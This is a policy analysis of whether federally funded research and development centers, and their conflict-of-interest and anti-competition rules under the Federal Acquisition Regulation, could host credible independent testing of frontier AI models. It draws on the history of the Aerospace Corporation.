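# FFRDC independence and conflict-of-interest rules as a basis for credible AI testing

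## FFRDCs and the trust problem in AI testing

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a university, nonprofit or private company runs for a US government agency. The agency, called the sponsor, funds and oversees the center and is accountable for it. The organization that runs the center, called the parent, may also do quite different business of its own. FFRDCs have access to the secrets of the government and of companies that deal with it. In return, they must stay objective and free of conflicts of interest, and they may not use what they learn to compete with industry.

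Those rules might help with a newer problem, which is that the companies building the most capable AI models hold most of the evidence about how dangerous the models are. An outside tester needs to see a good part of that evidence, much of which would be very valuable to a competitor or a thief. The question is whether the companies could trust an FFRDC with it, and whether the public could believe what the FFRDC reported.

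The first FFRDCs date from the Second World War, when the government needed scientists it could not easily hire. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report, counted 41 centers and 12 sponsoring agencies as of February 2026. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 and the Department of Defense 10. FFRDCs' share of federally funded research and development rose from 5% in fiscal year 1953 to 17% in fiscal year 2024. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, the centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025. The federal government supplied 98.4% of that, and businesses supplied $256.7 million, or about 0.8%.

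The centers vary widely in size and in who runs them. A partnership of the research nonprofit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California runs Los Alamos National Laboratory, which spent $3.9 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Department of Defense. RAND, a nonprofit that studies public policy, has run Project Air Force since 1946 and also runs three other FFRDCs. The nonprofit MITRE runs six, including the small National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which is sponsored by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST therefore already sponsors an FFRDC in a field close to AI testing, and it also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. An operator can also belong to a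 commercial firm. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) shows a subsidiary of Honeywell, the industrial conglomerate, as the operator of Sandia National Laboratories.

Contractors run FFRDCs, even those with "national laboratory" in their names, while civil servants staff agency laboratories under government rules on pay and hiring. Many of those rules do not apply to FFRDCs, which matters for AI testing because the people who can test a frontier model could also earn a living by building one.

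An FFRDC has a longer and closer relationship with its sponsor than an ordinary contractor, which typically bids for each job separately. An FFRDC's agreement runs for up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it repeatedly. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. Federal law lets agencies award these contracts without competition. The center also gets access to government and supplier data beyond what a normal contract allows, and gives up some commercial freedom in exchange.

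Observers disagree about whether the government still needs this special arrangement. Gallo cites the Defense Business Board, an advisory committee of business leaders, which wrote in 2016 that for-profit firms could by then provide most of the technical services once available only from an FFRDC. The board still saw sound reasons to use FFRDCs in many cases, such as avoiding conflicts of interest and drawing on access to confidential competitive information. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, had argued as early as 2012 that many private firms were also free of conflicts, at least in systems engineering. The council's members would get the work, so its claim should be discounted somewhat. But both sides see an FFRDC's advantage over a good private firm as coming much more from its position than from its skill.

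The 1967 criteria for FFRDCs, reproduced in the notes to the *Master Government List*, excluded organizations engaged primarily in "routine quality control and testing". The government has since revised those criteria, and frontier model testing would be hard to call routine anyway. The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for an evaluator to certify any system as safe.

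### What an evaluator needs to see

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. An evaluator gives such a model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer system, to test whether it could help someone do serious harm. The usefulness of the result depends on what the developer lets the evaluator see, and each further level of access exposes something more sensitive.

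Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but released models have safeguards, such as training, filters and monitors, that make them refuse or block dangerous requests. When a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards stopped it from answering. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that query limits can leave the tester with too few results for sound statistics, and that testing after release comes too late to affect the decision to release.

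The next step is therefore to test a version of the model with the safeguards reduced or removed. The AI Security Institute considers this kind of access essential. Someone may eventually get around the safeguards, and the tester wants to know what the model could then help that person do. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply such versions to the government under CAISI's agreements of May 2026. Such a version is itself a hazard, because a dishonest evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack.

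Outside testers can also have varying access to the developer's internal test records. At a minimum, the developer attests, yes or no, that its own results do not contradict the outsider's. At most, it hands over full reports and the transcripts of its own attempts to break the safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access between these two levels for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of a risk report by the developer Anthropic. METR saw five passages that the public version leaves out, read a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

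Reasoning traces are the text that a model generates while working through a problem, before its final answer. They help a tester tell whether the model refused a task or could not do it, and they may show dangerous reasoning that the answer leaves out. A rival could also use them as training material. Charnock and colleagues place raw traces in their lowest category of pre-release access, together with plain querying, so the order here is only rough.

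Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. An evaluator can examine much of a model's internals without holding a copy. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. Black-box access lets the evaluator send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and the option of training the model further on chosen data. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and alter the model's internal states, which can reveal dangerous abilities that questioning alone misses. Evaluators can get even white-box access through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or by working at the developer's premises. Access without a copy is still risky, because the next-word probabilities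 alone can be enough to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and white-box access might let an attacker reconstruct some of the weights.

Training methods come last. They include what went into the data, how the company filtered it, how it generated artificial data and what it did to make the model safe. Knowing them helps evaluators guess which dangerous abilities to look for. The methods are arguably more sensitive than the weights, because they would help a rival build its next model, whereas stolen weights would give it only an existing one. Evaluators can also remember a method after they leave, even if they take no files.

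### What developers fear

Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several AI companies may unintentionally pass one company's know-how to its rivals, simply by having learned what works there. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about shared auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and they call for waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, in either direction. Anyone assessing an FFRDC would also have to examine its parent organization, because the ban on competing for federal contracts applies to the center but not to the parent.

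Theft by outsiders is a separate danger. Every additional place that holds weights or sensitive records is another place to break into. The evaluator's findings are also worth stealing, because a list of methods that defeat a model's safeguards shows how to misuse it. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely, and they expect that companies can manage the risk with temporary accounts, access logs, and access limited to what each person needs. They may be right, but they rely on what works in other industries, and a financial auditor rarely handles a single file whose theft would give away the whole product.

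Developers may also fear what the government would do with the findings. An agency that learns of a dangerous ability could press for a delay, restrict who may use the model or want the ability for its own purposes. It is hard to establish how often this fear determines what a company does, but there is at least one sign that it is realistic. *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, a commentary on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6, reported that only users specifically approved by the White House could get access during the first stage of release. That restriction may have had nothing to do with an evaluator's results, but it lets the government decide who may use a company's product. An FFRDC offers less distance from the government than a private evaluator would, because it must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, which is a government agency.

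Finally, the evaluator may publish a report that embarrasses the developer, reveals its techniques or shows attackers where its safeguards are weak. Developers can protect themselves with nondisclosure agreements and a right to review the text.

### Two kinds of trust

In AI testing, a developer has to trust that its secrets are safe, and the public has to trust that the verdict is honest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see enough to satisfy themselves and outsiders, under arrangements safe enough to put the audited company at ease. These aims can conflict, because a contract term that satisfies the developer may itself make an outsider doubt the result.

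For an evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to its model GPT-5.6 Sol, including the raw reasoning traces and a version without guardrails, and told METR about incidents inside the company (METR, 2026). METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and METR says that it changed no conclusion because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. That warning would apply even if everyone behaved properly, because readers cannot check whether they did.

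METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied internal models and non-public records without getting a right to approve the final publication. They could, however, redact information about themselves, and any of them could have left the project silently before agreeing to the use of its information. METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relations with the companies, which made it slower to contest redactions and in some cases led it to hold back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. These effects did not come from fees. METR states on its page *Featured Research* that it takes no compensation for risk assessments, though companies do give it access and free use of their models.

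An FFRDC would have a sponsoring agency's funding and rules against conflicts of interest, so it would have less to lose by displeasing a developer. It would still need the developer to grant it access as long as testing is voluntary. It would also depend on the agency for its budget and the renewal of its agreement. That may reassure citizens who distrust the companies, but not those who suspect that the government wants a particular verdict.

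### Four questions for each case

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a light audit of a frontier system might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most demanding kinds several million dollars a year. For the more demanding audits, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. FFRDCs appear to meet this condition because 98.4% of their funding is federal, but that figure covers only research spending at the centers. The parent organization's other income also matters.

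It also matters which individuals can see the secrets. The AI Security Institute keeps a list of names for each group of staff, limits people's access to what they need to know, and uses code names for the companies and for each pre-release test. An FFRDC's list would have to specify what the sponsor's officials and the parent organization's managers can see, as well as what the testers can see.

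Control over publication includes vetoes and less visible powers such as redaction, delay and withdrawal. OpenAI held a veto over parts of METR's June evaluation. When an FFRDC does the testing, its sponsor is a third party alongside the tester and the developer, and may also want a say in what is published.

The last question is what happens after a breach. Brundage and colleagues call for contractual liability and for professional sanctions against auditors who mishandle information. The record at FFRDCs is mixed. Gallo recounts that two computer hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000. In 2004, the mishandling of classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student closed the laboratory for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. In 2018 the Department of Energy gave the contract to a new operator because of concerns about the old one's performance, including on health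 and safety, although the University of California belonged to both teams. Closing a laboratory or changing its operator more or less punishes the people responsible, but it doesn't help a company whose model weights are already on someone else's servers. AI testing therefore also raises the question of who would compensate the developer, and whether anyone could.

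## What the acquisition regulation requires

The rules for FFRDCs are part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs how US agencies buy goods and services. They fill a few pages of Part 35, on research and development contracts, and most of the wording dates from 1990. The government is now rewriting the whole FAR, so the FFRDC rules currently exist in two versions, which differ on some points that would matter to an AI developer.

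### Which version applies

The older version, section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, and its seven numbered subsections, is still the text in the Code of Federal Regulations. The newer version is subpart 35.4, which the government publishes on its *FAR Overhaul* page. The FAR Council, the interagency body responsible for the rewrite, began in 2025 by posting model texts, which an agency could adopt immediately by issuing a "deviation", an authorized departure from the codified regulation. Formal rulemaking, in which the government publishes a draft and takes public comments, began in June 2026, when OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three releases.

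Part 35 reached that stage on September 18, 2026, in a proposed rule that also covers Parts 16 and 17 (Federal Register document 2026-19160). Comments are due by October 19. The law firm Wiley notes in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that the council has given no date for a final rule. ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) lists three key changes to Part 35. None concerns FFRDCs, which is weak evidence that subpart 35.4 will survive unchanged. Wiley warns in the first installment of the same analysis that this round of proposals goes well beyond the earlier deviations.

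Most contracting officers now work from the overhauled text. The Department of Defense has required its contracting officers to use it since February 1, 2026, under *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, and Wiley reports that nearly all federal agencies have adopted the model deviations. Someone drafting an agreement for an AI testing center under NIST would probably start from subpart 35.4, after checking that the Commerce Department had adopted the overhauled Part 35.

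Much of the FAR consists of instructions to agencies about what to put in their contracts, and a center's enforceable duties come mainly from its agreement with its sponsor. A center that signed its agreement before the overhaul may therefore remain under the old wording until its next renewal.

### Access to data

Under the codified text, an FFRDC has more access than a contractor normally gets. It can see data that belong to the government or to suppliers, even when the data are sensitive or proprietary, and it can also use equipment and property and deal with employees. The overhauled text calls this "special access" and specifies that the employees and property are the government's.

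Neither version defines "supplier". In ordinary usage, a supplier is a company that sells something to the government. The word fits satellite manufacturers whose technical files a center has to read when it helps the Air Force choose a satellite, but it fits AI testing less well. A frontier developer that sells an agency the use of its models is a supplier, but it is doubtful whether an unreleased model that no agency has bought counts as supplier data. A developer that sells the government nothing is hardly a supplier. It could still choose to show the center its data, but the center's access would then depend on that consent, and the FAR would add very little.

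The clause also gives a center no power to compel access. It describes the access a center has because it works for an agency. The FFRDC rules don't require companies to open their files, so a developer could withhold its reasoning traces or training methods without breaching those rules.

### Objectivity, independence and disclosure

In return for its access, an FFRDC must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, be free of organizational conflicts of interest, and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. Both versions impose these duties, with only small changes in wording.

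Both versions define "sponsor", "primary sponsor" and "nonsponsor", but neither defines "objectivity" or "independence". This causes little trouble for much of the centers' work. When a center advises the Navy on which of two radars to buy, the obvious danger is that a manufacturer will influence the advice. The Navy has to use the radar it buys, so it has good reason to want honest advice, and independence from industry is enough.

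AI testing is different because the sponsor, which controls the center's budget and renewal, may have a stake in the result. The public would then want the center to be independent of the agency as well, but that independence is hard to find in the FAR. Both versions describe the center's work as integral to the agency's mission. No clause gives a center the right to publish a finding that its sponsor would rather withhold, though it seems fair to read a duty to operate "in the public interest" as going beyond loyalty to the sponsor.

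The closest thing to such a right is a general rule for research contracts, also in Part 35. Contractors must deliver scientific and technical reports, and agencies should share the results with other agencies and the private sector, subject to the rules on national security and data protection. The rule favors openness but leaves the decision to the agency.

As a condition for founding a center, both versions require it to disclose its affairs "(as an FFRDC)". That wording appears to exclude the parent organization's other activities. A sponsor would learn who had paid the center, but might need another rule to learn that an AI developer had paid the parent.

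Under an additional rule, the Department of Defense may not fund one of its FFRDCs if a member of the center's board also sits on the board of a profit-making company under contract to the department, unless the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy. The rule would cover a trustee who was also a director of an AI company with a Pentagon contract, but not one who only owned a large block of that company's shares or who was a director of an AI company with no Pentagon contract.

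### Three kinds of conflict

An organizational conflict of interest arises when a contractor's other interests or information could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. The FFRDC rules use the term without defining it. In January 2025, the Department of Defense, the General Services Administration and NASA proposed detailed definitions in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), distinguishing three kinds of conflict.

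The first is impaired objectivity. A contractor has this conflict if it or an affiliate has a financial or other interest that might keep it from giving the government impartial advice. Suppose a university runs a center that tests frontier models, and one of the developers pays for a large research institute elsewhere on campus. The testers may never meet anyone from the institute, but the university could lose a lot of money if a harsh report offended the developer.

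Unequal access to information means that a contractor or its affiliate has information from the government that other bidders lack and that could help it win a contract. While testing models for an agency, a center might see unpublished plans for an AI system the agency intends to buy. If the center's parent then bid to build that system, it would know more than its rivals about what the agency wanted.

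Biased ground rules arise when a contractor, while working on one government contract, influences the requirements or selection criteria for another. For example, a center might design the test that every model must pass before agencies may buy it. If an affiliate of the center later competed for the contract to run that test, it would be competing under rules the center had written. The proposing agencies noted that the bias need not be intentional.

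The drafters were trying to protect government purchasing, so their definitions protect an AI developer only where its interests coincide with that aim. They defined unequal access to cover information that the government provides and that gives an advantage in winning government contracts. If a developer explains its training methods directly to the center, and the center's parent uses them to improve a commercial product, the definition does not cover the case, even though this is the harm the developer feared most. The agencies had proposed earlier rules on unequal access to nonpublic information in 2011, but they withdrew that proposal in March 2021 because so much time had passed.

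For ordinary contractors, the 2025 proposal offered several ways to deal with a conflict. The contracting officer could avoid it, for example by taking advice from more than one contractor, or could bar the contractor from certain later contracts. The contractor could also reduce the risk under a plan that became part of its contract, for example with a firewall that keeps the people who have the information apart from colleagues who are preparing a bid. For a conflict of impaired objectivity, the officer could also accept the risk if it was manageable and the expected benefit of using the contractor outweighed it. This last option would have been a change, because existing case law requires the officer to determine that a conflict has been adequately mitigated.

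It is unclear whether an FFRDC could use the option of accepted risk. A center must be "free" of organizational conflicts, and on a strict reading, accepting a conflict does not remove it. The question could easily arise in AI testing, since the universities and research nonprofits skilled enough to test frontier models are likely to have ties to the companies that build them. An agency with few candidates would be tempted to accept the risk, and might be right to. But someone who already doubted the center's verdict would hardly be reassured to learn that the government had considered the possible bias and accepted it.

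In one of the proposal's examples of a conflict, a federal regulator hires a consulting firm whose employees are also working for a private client that the agency regulates. A tester who evaluates a developer's model for the government while advising that developer on its next one would be in a similar position. The match isn't exact, because CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and is probably not a regulator in the example's sense.

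Comments on the 2025 proposal closed on March 17, and in April the president ordered a rewrite of the whole FAR. The proposal would have moved the conflict rules from Part 9 to Part 3. National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) lists Part 9 among the parts that the council reopened in September 2026 under a new case number. It is unsettled how much of the proposed text will survive in the final regulation, and the proposal's definitions are not currently binding.

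The three categories have a firmer basis because Congress named them in the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act of December 2022. That law directs the council to put definitions and illustrative examples in the FAR. The overhaul has generally moved examples out of the FAR and into nonregulatory guidance, so the council will have to make an exception here or find another way to satisfy the statute.

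### Competing with industry

The limit on competition dates from disputes over missile contractors in the 1950s. The codified text first presents it as a statement of purpose: "It is not the Government's intent" for an FFRDC to use its inside information or access to facilities to compete with private firms. Under the overhauled text, FFRDCs "must not" do so.

The old rules firmly prohibited only one kind of competition. Every sponsor had to bar its center, in the sponsoring agreement or agency policy, from competing with other organizations when a federal agency requested proposals, except for contracts to operate an FFRDC. If a center had learned how a developer filtered its training data and then used the method in a product for hospitals, it would have gone against the government's stated intent without clearly breaking a rule. The new wording prohibits this. For AI developers, the broader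 prohibition is probably the most valuable change in the overhaul, although the sponsor would still have to enforce it.

Both versions exempt the parent organization, but *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting*, the law firm Schwabe's marked-up copy from July 2025, shows a small difference in wording. Under the old wording, the prohibition on bidding "is not required to be applied" to the parent or its other subsidiaries in their business outside the center, which left a sponsor free to apply it anyway. Under the new wording, the restriction "does not apply" to them. A sponsor can presumably still negotiate a wider ban, since the listed terms are only a minimum, but the parent could now cite the regulation when refusing.

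The new "must not" does not clearly close this gap, because it applies to FFRDCs and a parent is not an FFRDC. If an employee of the center passed a developer's secret to the parent's commercial division, the text would support the argument that the center had used its privileged access to compete. It would also support the argument that the center had not competed with anyone and the parent was free to sell what it liked.

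There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A university or large research nonprofit would be reluctant to run a center if doing so shut it out of all other federal work, and the government would then have fewer operators to choose from. How much harm the exemption does depends on how well the center is separated from the rest of the organization. Both versions require the center to be autonomous or an "identifiable separate operating unit" of its parent. Neither requires separate computer systems, separate managers, or a waiting period before a tester can move to the parent's other business. A developer who wanted any of these would have to negotiate for it.

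The Department of Defense makes one more exception, for three centers that work mainly as research laboratories: Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Center for Communications and Computing, which the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses runs. These centers may respond to solicitations for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or technology transfer. Laboratories like these would be natural candidates for testing AI models, but a developer that let one examine its model might later have to compete with it for Pentagon research money.

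### Work for others

The codified text allows an FFRDC to work "for other than the sponsoring agency" under the Economy Act or other applicable legislation, provided the work is not otherwise available from the private sector. The Economy Act lets one federal agency buy goods or services through another. The overhauled text keeps the private-sector condition but describes the clients as "agencies other than its sponsor".

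The rest of subpart 35.4 doesn't rule out a company paying a center to test its model, although the new sentence seems to when read alone. A nonsponsor is still any organization "in or outside of the Federal Government" that funds specific work at the center without being party to the sponsoring agreement, and the sponsor must still decide which nonsponsors the center may work for. The old list of possible nonsponsors included profit-making organizations, while the new one names only federal agencies, state or local governments, and nonprofits. These are only examples, so the omission is not a ban. But both changes weigh against company-funded testing, and a sponsor that wanted to let developers pay its center would be wise to find clear authority in another statute.

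Brundage and colleagues argue against letting developers fund the more demanding audits, so it may be just as well if developers cannot pay. A sponsor that covered the whole cost of testing would also avoid the problem of outside work, because the definition of a nonsponsor depends on who funds the work. A developer that supplied a model and no money would not be a nonsponsor. The FAR does not specify whether other contributions, such as a large amount of free computing for the tests, count as funding.

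The condition that the work be unavailable from the private sector could also cause disputes. If an agency other than the sponsor asked a center to test a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, METR or a commercial evaluator could object that private organizations already do such work. The center might answer that none of them can combine the test with classified knowledge of real attacks. That answer would be much less convincing for an ordinary test of whether a model follows its safeguards.

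Under both the old and the overhauled rules, all work at a center must fall within its purpose, mission, general scope of effort or special competency. The old rules made the sponsor responsible for ensuring that work for nonsponsors met this requirement, but the overhaul dropped that sentence. Sponsors will probably keep checking, since it is their center, but a private evaluator that thought a center was improperly competing with it would find it harder to say who was at fault.

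### Agreement, founding and renewal

The sponsoring agreement or the sponsor's own policies must cover at least five matters. They must state the center's purpose, provide for an orderly end to the relationship (including who owns the assets and who takes on the liabilities), and contain a method for identifying the center's retained earnings and a plan for using them. They must also include the ban on competing for federal contracts and the rules on outside work. The five-year limit applies to each renewal as well as to the first term.

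None of the five concerns how the center handles other parties' confidential information. A sponsor could sign a compliant agreement without deciding which of its own officials may see a developer's data, where the center stores it or who approves a published report. The sponsor can add such terms, and would need to for AI testing, but a developer cannot infer from the label "FFRDC" that these protections exist.

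The terms for ending the relationship have a similar gap. When a sponsor no longer needs a center, it must either transfer the sponsorship to another agency or phase the center out. The agreement has to settle what happens to the center's assets, but the rules do not mention data that an outside company has lent it. A developer might agree to share its test records with a center sponsored by the Commerce Department, only for the sponsorship to move to the Department of Defense some years later. The FFRDC rules would not require anyone to ask for the developer's consent.

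Before founding a center, an agency must verify that existing sources cannot effectively meet the need. This would be the main obstacle for a new AI testing center. The agency would have to explain why CAISI, an existing FFRDC or a private evaluator could not do the work. Under the overhauled text, it must also publish at least one notice, 90 days or more before the contract action, and ask for comments, which would give private evaluators a chance to object. The agency must also notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set up cost controls and get the agency head's approval.

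The regulation also requires the government to have enough expertise to evaluate the center's work adequately and objectively. This is harder in AI than in most fields. An FFRDC is useful partly because it can hire people the government cannot, but the government needs some people with similar expertise to judge their work. CAISI's staff could fill this role, and a new center would then add to CAISI's work without replacing it.

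The same tests apply when a sponsor changes the basic purpose and mission of an existing center. NIST could not turn its cybersecurity center into a general AI testing laboratory without meeting them, although it might argue that the center's mission already covered testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Congress also requires the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and NASA to submit a report on a center's purpose and mission, and then wait 60 days, before using Defense Department appropriations to operate any FFRDC that did not exist before June 2, 1986. The law does not list the Commerce Department among the agencies covered by this requirement.

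Before each renewal, the sponsor must carry out a comprehensive review. It must determine whether it still has the technical needs the center serves and whether someone else could meet them. It also assesses how well the center has served those needs, including its ability to maintain objectivity and independence, and whether the center's managers run it cost-effectively. Finally, the sponsor must confirm that the center still meets the founding conditions. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to continue the sponsorship.

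This review is the only regular examination of a center's independence that the rules require, and the head of the agency that depends on the center's work makes the decision. This arrangement is sensible for a radar laboratory but risky for a center whose findings the public is supposed to believe, because the sponsor could reward compliance and describe it as responsiveness to its needs. The rules do not require the sponsor to consult the companies whose data the center holds or to publish the review.

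### If a secret gets out

The FFRDC rules give no remedy to a developer whose secrets leak from a center. The center owes its duties to the government, and the sponsor's main sanctions are to end the agreement or decline to renew it. Because the developer is not a party to the sponsoring agreement, it would need a separate contract with the center, or another law such as trade secret law, to claim damages. Even with a good claim, it might not recover its loss, since the secrets could be worth billions and the center might be a nonprofit with a small reserve.

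Under Department of Defense rules for research contracts, the government can, with the approval of the secretary concerned, promise to cover a contractor's liability for risks that the contract specifically defines as "unusually hazardous". This can include third-party claims for loss of or damage to property that insurance does not pay. A Pentagon sponsor could try to define the theft of model weights as such a risk. But the provision protects the contractor, so the developer would first have to establish its claim against the center. It would also have to persuade a court that it lost property when a thief copied the weights, even though it still has the original.

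## The Aerospace Corporation: how the ban on competing began

The ban on competing grew out of the US Air Force's program to build an intercontinental ballistic missile. In 1954 the Air Force put a small new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, in technical charge of much larger ones, which had to show their designs to a firm that might someday compete with them. The argument over this arrangement lasted about six years, until the Air Force sponsored a nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, to advise it.

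### A technical director for the missile program

In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised the Air Force to put a new group of scientists and engineers in charge of the whole Atlas missile project. The aircraft manufacturer Convair had been working on the missile since 1946, and had spent its own money on it after the Air Force canceled the program in 1948. Convair expected to be the prime contractor, the company that designs a weapon and hires other firms to supply the parts. But the Air Force's scientific advisers doubted that any aircraft company had enough scientific expertise for the job.

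On August 24, 1954, the Air Force's missile office recommended that Ramo-Wooldridge direct the engineering of the missile but "remain ineligible as at present" to develop or produce the missile or any of its components. The Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee (1960), a panel led by Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology that later reviewed the program, reproduced the message. The missile office saw an advantage in a new company with no missile to sell, because its technical advice could be objective. The Air Force approved the plan in September and restated the ban in a memorandum of February 24, 1955, when it needed to calm the aircraft industry.

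Ramo-Wooldridge had to see the other companies' designs because the Air Force had divided the missile into parts, such as the airframe, the engines and the nose cone, and hired a separate "associate" contractor for each. A change in one part usually forced changes in the others. When Ramo-Wooldridge studied Convair's nose cone, for instance, it found that a blunter shape would cut its weight from about 7,000 pounds to 3,500. The whole missile could shrink from 460,000 pounds to 240,000 and fly with three engines instead of five. The finding was very useful to the Air Force, but it also showed Convair how much power an outsider had over its product.

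The firm also had some influence over who got the work. According to Air Force/Space Digest (1964), its staff gave technical advice on the bids for missile components but had no say in the final decision. That limit may not have reassured losing bidders, since the advisers had read their proposals.

### Why the bar on hardware was not enough

Convair and the Aircraft Industries Association campaigned against Ramo-Wooldridge in the winter of 1954–55. They had selfish reasons, since Convair wanted the job and the aircraft companies expected to lose profits. But they also feared that the firm would become a dangerous competitor, and its finances gave them some grounds for this. The Air Force had barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’—Who's Got a Better Way?* (1961) reported that most of the firm's money came from Thompson Products, which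 continued to manufacture missile components.

In 1958 the two companies merged into Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, later TRW, and the missile work went to a subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories (STL). According to Astronautics Now, a space history site, internal barriers separated TRW from STL, and TRW faced limits on the hardware contracts it could bid for. TRW disliked the limits, and its rivals, whose designs were at stake, still complained of an unfair advantage. The limits on TRW were stricter than the present FAR, which exempts an FFRDC's parent from the ban on competing.

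One weakness of the bar was that it restricted what the firm could make but not how its engineers used what they had learned. An engineer who had spent three years reading other companies' guidance designs could help TRW bid on a different program without making any parts for the Atlas. The Management Study Committee wanted the Air Force's adviser to be "basically non-competitive", and it counted experimental systems and new technical approaches as competition, along with production hardware. By that standard, an organization that trained its own experimental AI models would be competing with frontier developers even if it never sold one.

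The ban would also last only as long as the Air Force was willing to keep it, and a company with shareholders always had a reason to ask for exceptions. STL's ownership could also change. The committee noted that the Air Force would not accept a public sale of TRW's stake in STL. It did not explain why, but a buyer would have acquired a staff who knew the designs of much of the industry.

Even a scrupulous firm would have had trouble keeping the contractors' confidence. If STL advised the Air Force to reject a company's engine, the company could not tell whether the engine was bad or TRW hoped to sell something in its place. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that a profit-making adviser would sometimes be accused of serving itself even when its decision was honest, and that it would become less useful to the Air Force as other contractors lost confidence in it. C. W. Halligan, the president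 of MITRE, which did similar work on electronic systems, conceded that a commercial firm might be objective but thought industry would question its evaluations anyway.

This argument doesn't depend on proof that STL misused a rival's design. The Management Study Committee met executives from Convair, Martin, Lockheed, Boeing and Douglas, and its report describes no such case. The committee concluded that the arrangement had worked extremely well, in both the quality of the missiles and the speed of the program. It wanted a change mainly because the emergency of 1954 had passed and STL had grown far beyond its original purpose.

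### A nonprofit takes over

The Air Force had solved a similar problem before. Project RAND began inside the Douglas Aircraft Company in 1946, but other manufacturers were suspicious of it, and in 1948 it moved to an independent nonprofit. In September 1959 the House Committee on Government Operations pressed for the same remedy, reporting that STL "must be converted into a nonprofit institution" if it was to have any future with the Air Force. The committee's military subcommittee, under Representative Chet Holifield, was critical of Pentagon management in general. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* quotes the subcommittee's complaint about "an air of improvisation".

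The Management Study Committee, which finished its work in January 1960, was less definite about the legal form. It recommended a civilian contractor with a privileged and continuing position, and it wanted competitive industry to eventually take over the detailed direction of individual projects. In notes that not every member agreed with, the committee added that the adviser should have no possible competitive advantage over the companies supplying the weapons. The notes considered both nonprofit and for-profit successors to STL. One attraction of a for-profit company was that the fee it negotiated for each project might limit its growth, whereas only the Air Force could restrain a nonprofit. One member thought STL could keep some of the work if the Air Force first removed it from competition.

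STL was determined to keep making a profit, so the Air Force sponsored a new company instead of converting STL. The Aerospace Corporation was formed under California law on June 3, 1960, with Ivan Getting as its first president, and its first annual report covers technical work from July 1. In May 1961, the House Committee on Government Operations published *Air Force ballistic missile management*, a report on the company's formation.

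As a nonprofit, Aerospace had no shareholders. Its general counsel, Jensen, explained in *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer* that the company could not pay dividends or unreasonable salaries and would risk its tax exemption if it went into commercial business. He concluded that it "poses no threat to industry". That slightly overstates the case, and Jensen, as the company's lawyer, was not a neutral observer. Tax law limits what a nonprofit can do with its money, but a nonprofit can still seek a larger staff and more contracts, and it can take work that private companies want.

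The Air Force evidently did not think nonprofit status was enough. In 1961 it issued a policy, printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, for Aerospace, MITRE, RAND and two similar companies. The companies would have to coordinate with the Air Force before working for another agency or a commercial client. The policy called for rules requiring trustees to disclose conflicting private interests and stay out of related decisions. It also dealt with inventions, since some of these companies saw much of other contractors' technical information. Contracting officers received guidance on taking ownership of the inventions for the government, so that a company could not profit privately from an idea it had picked up while supervising another contractor. An AI tester might well invent something while examining a developer's model, and a similar rule would keep the tester from selling it. But the government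 would then own the invention, which might not satisfy the developer.

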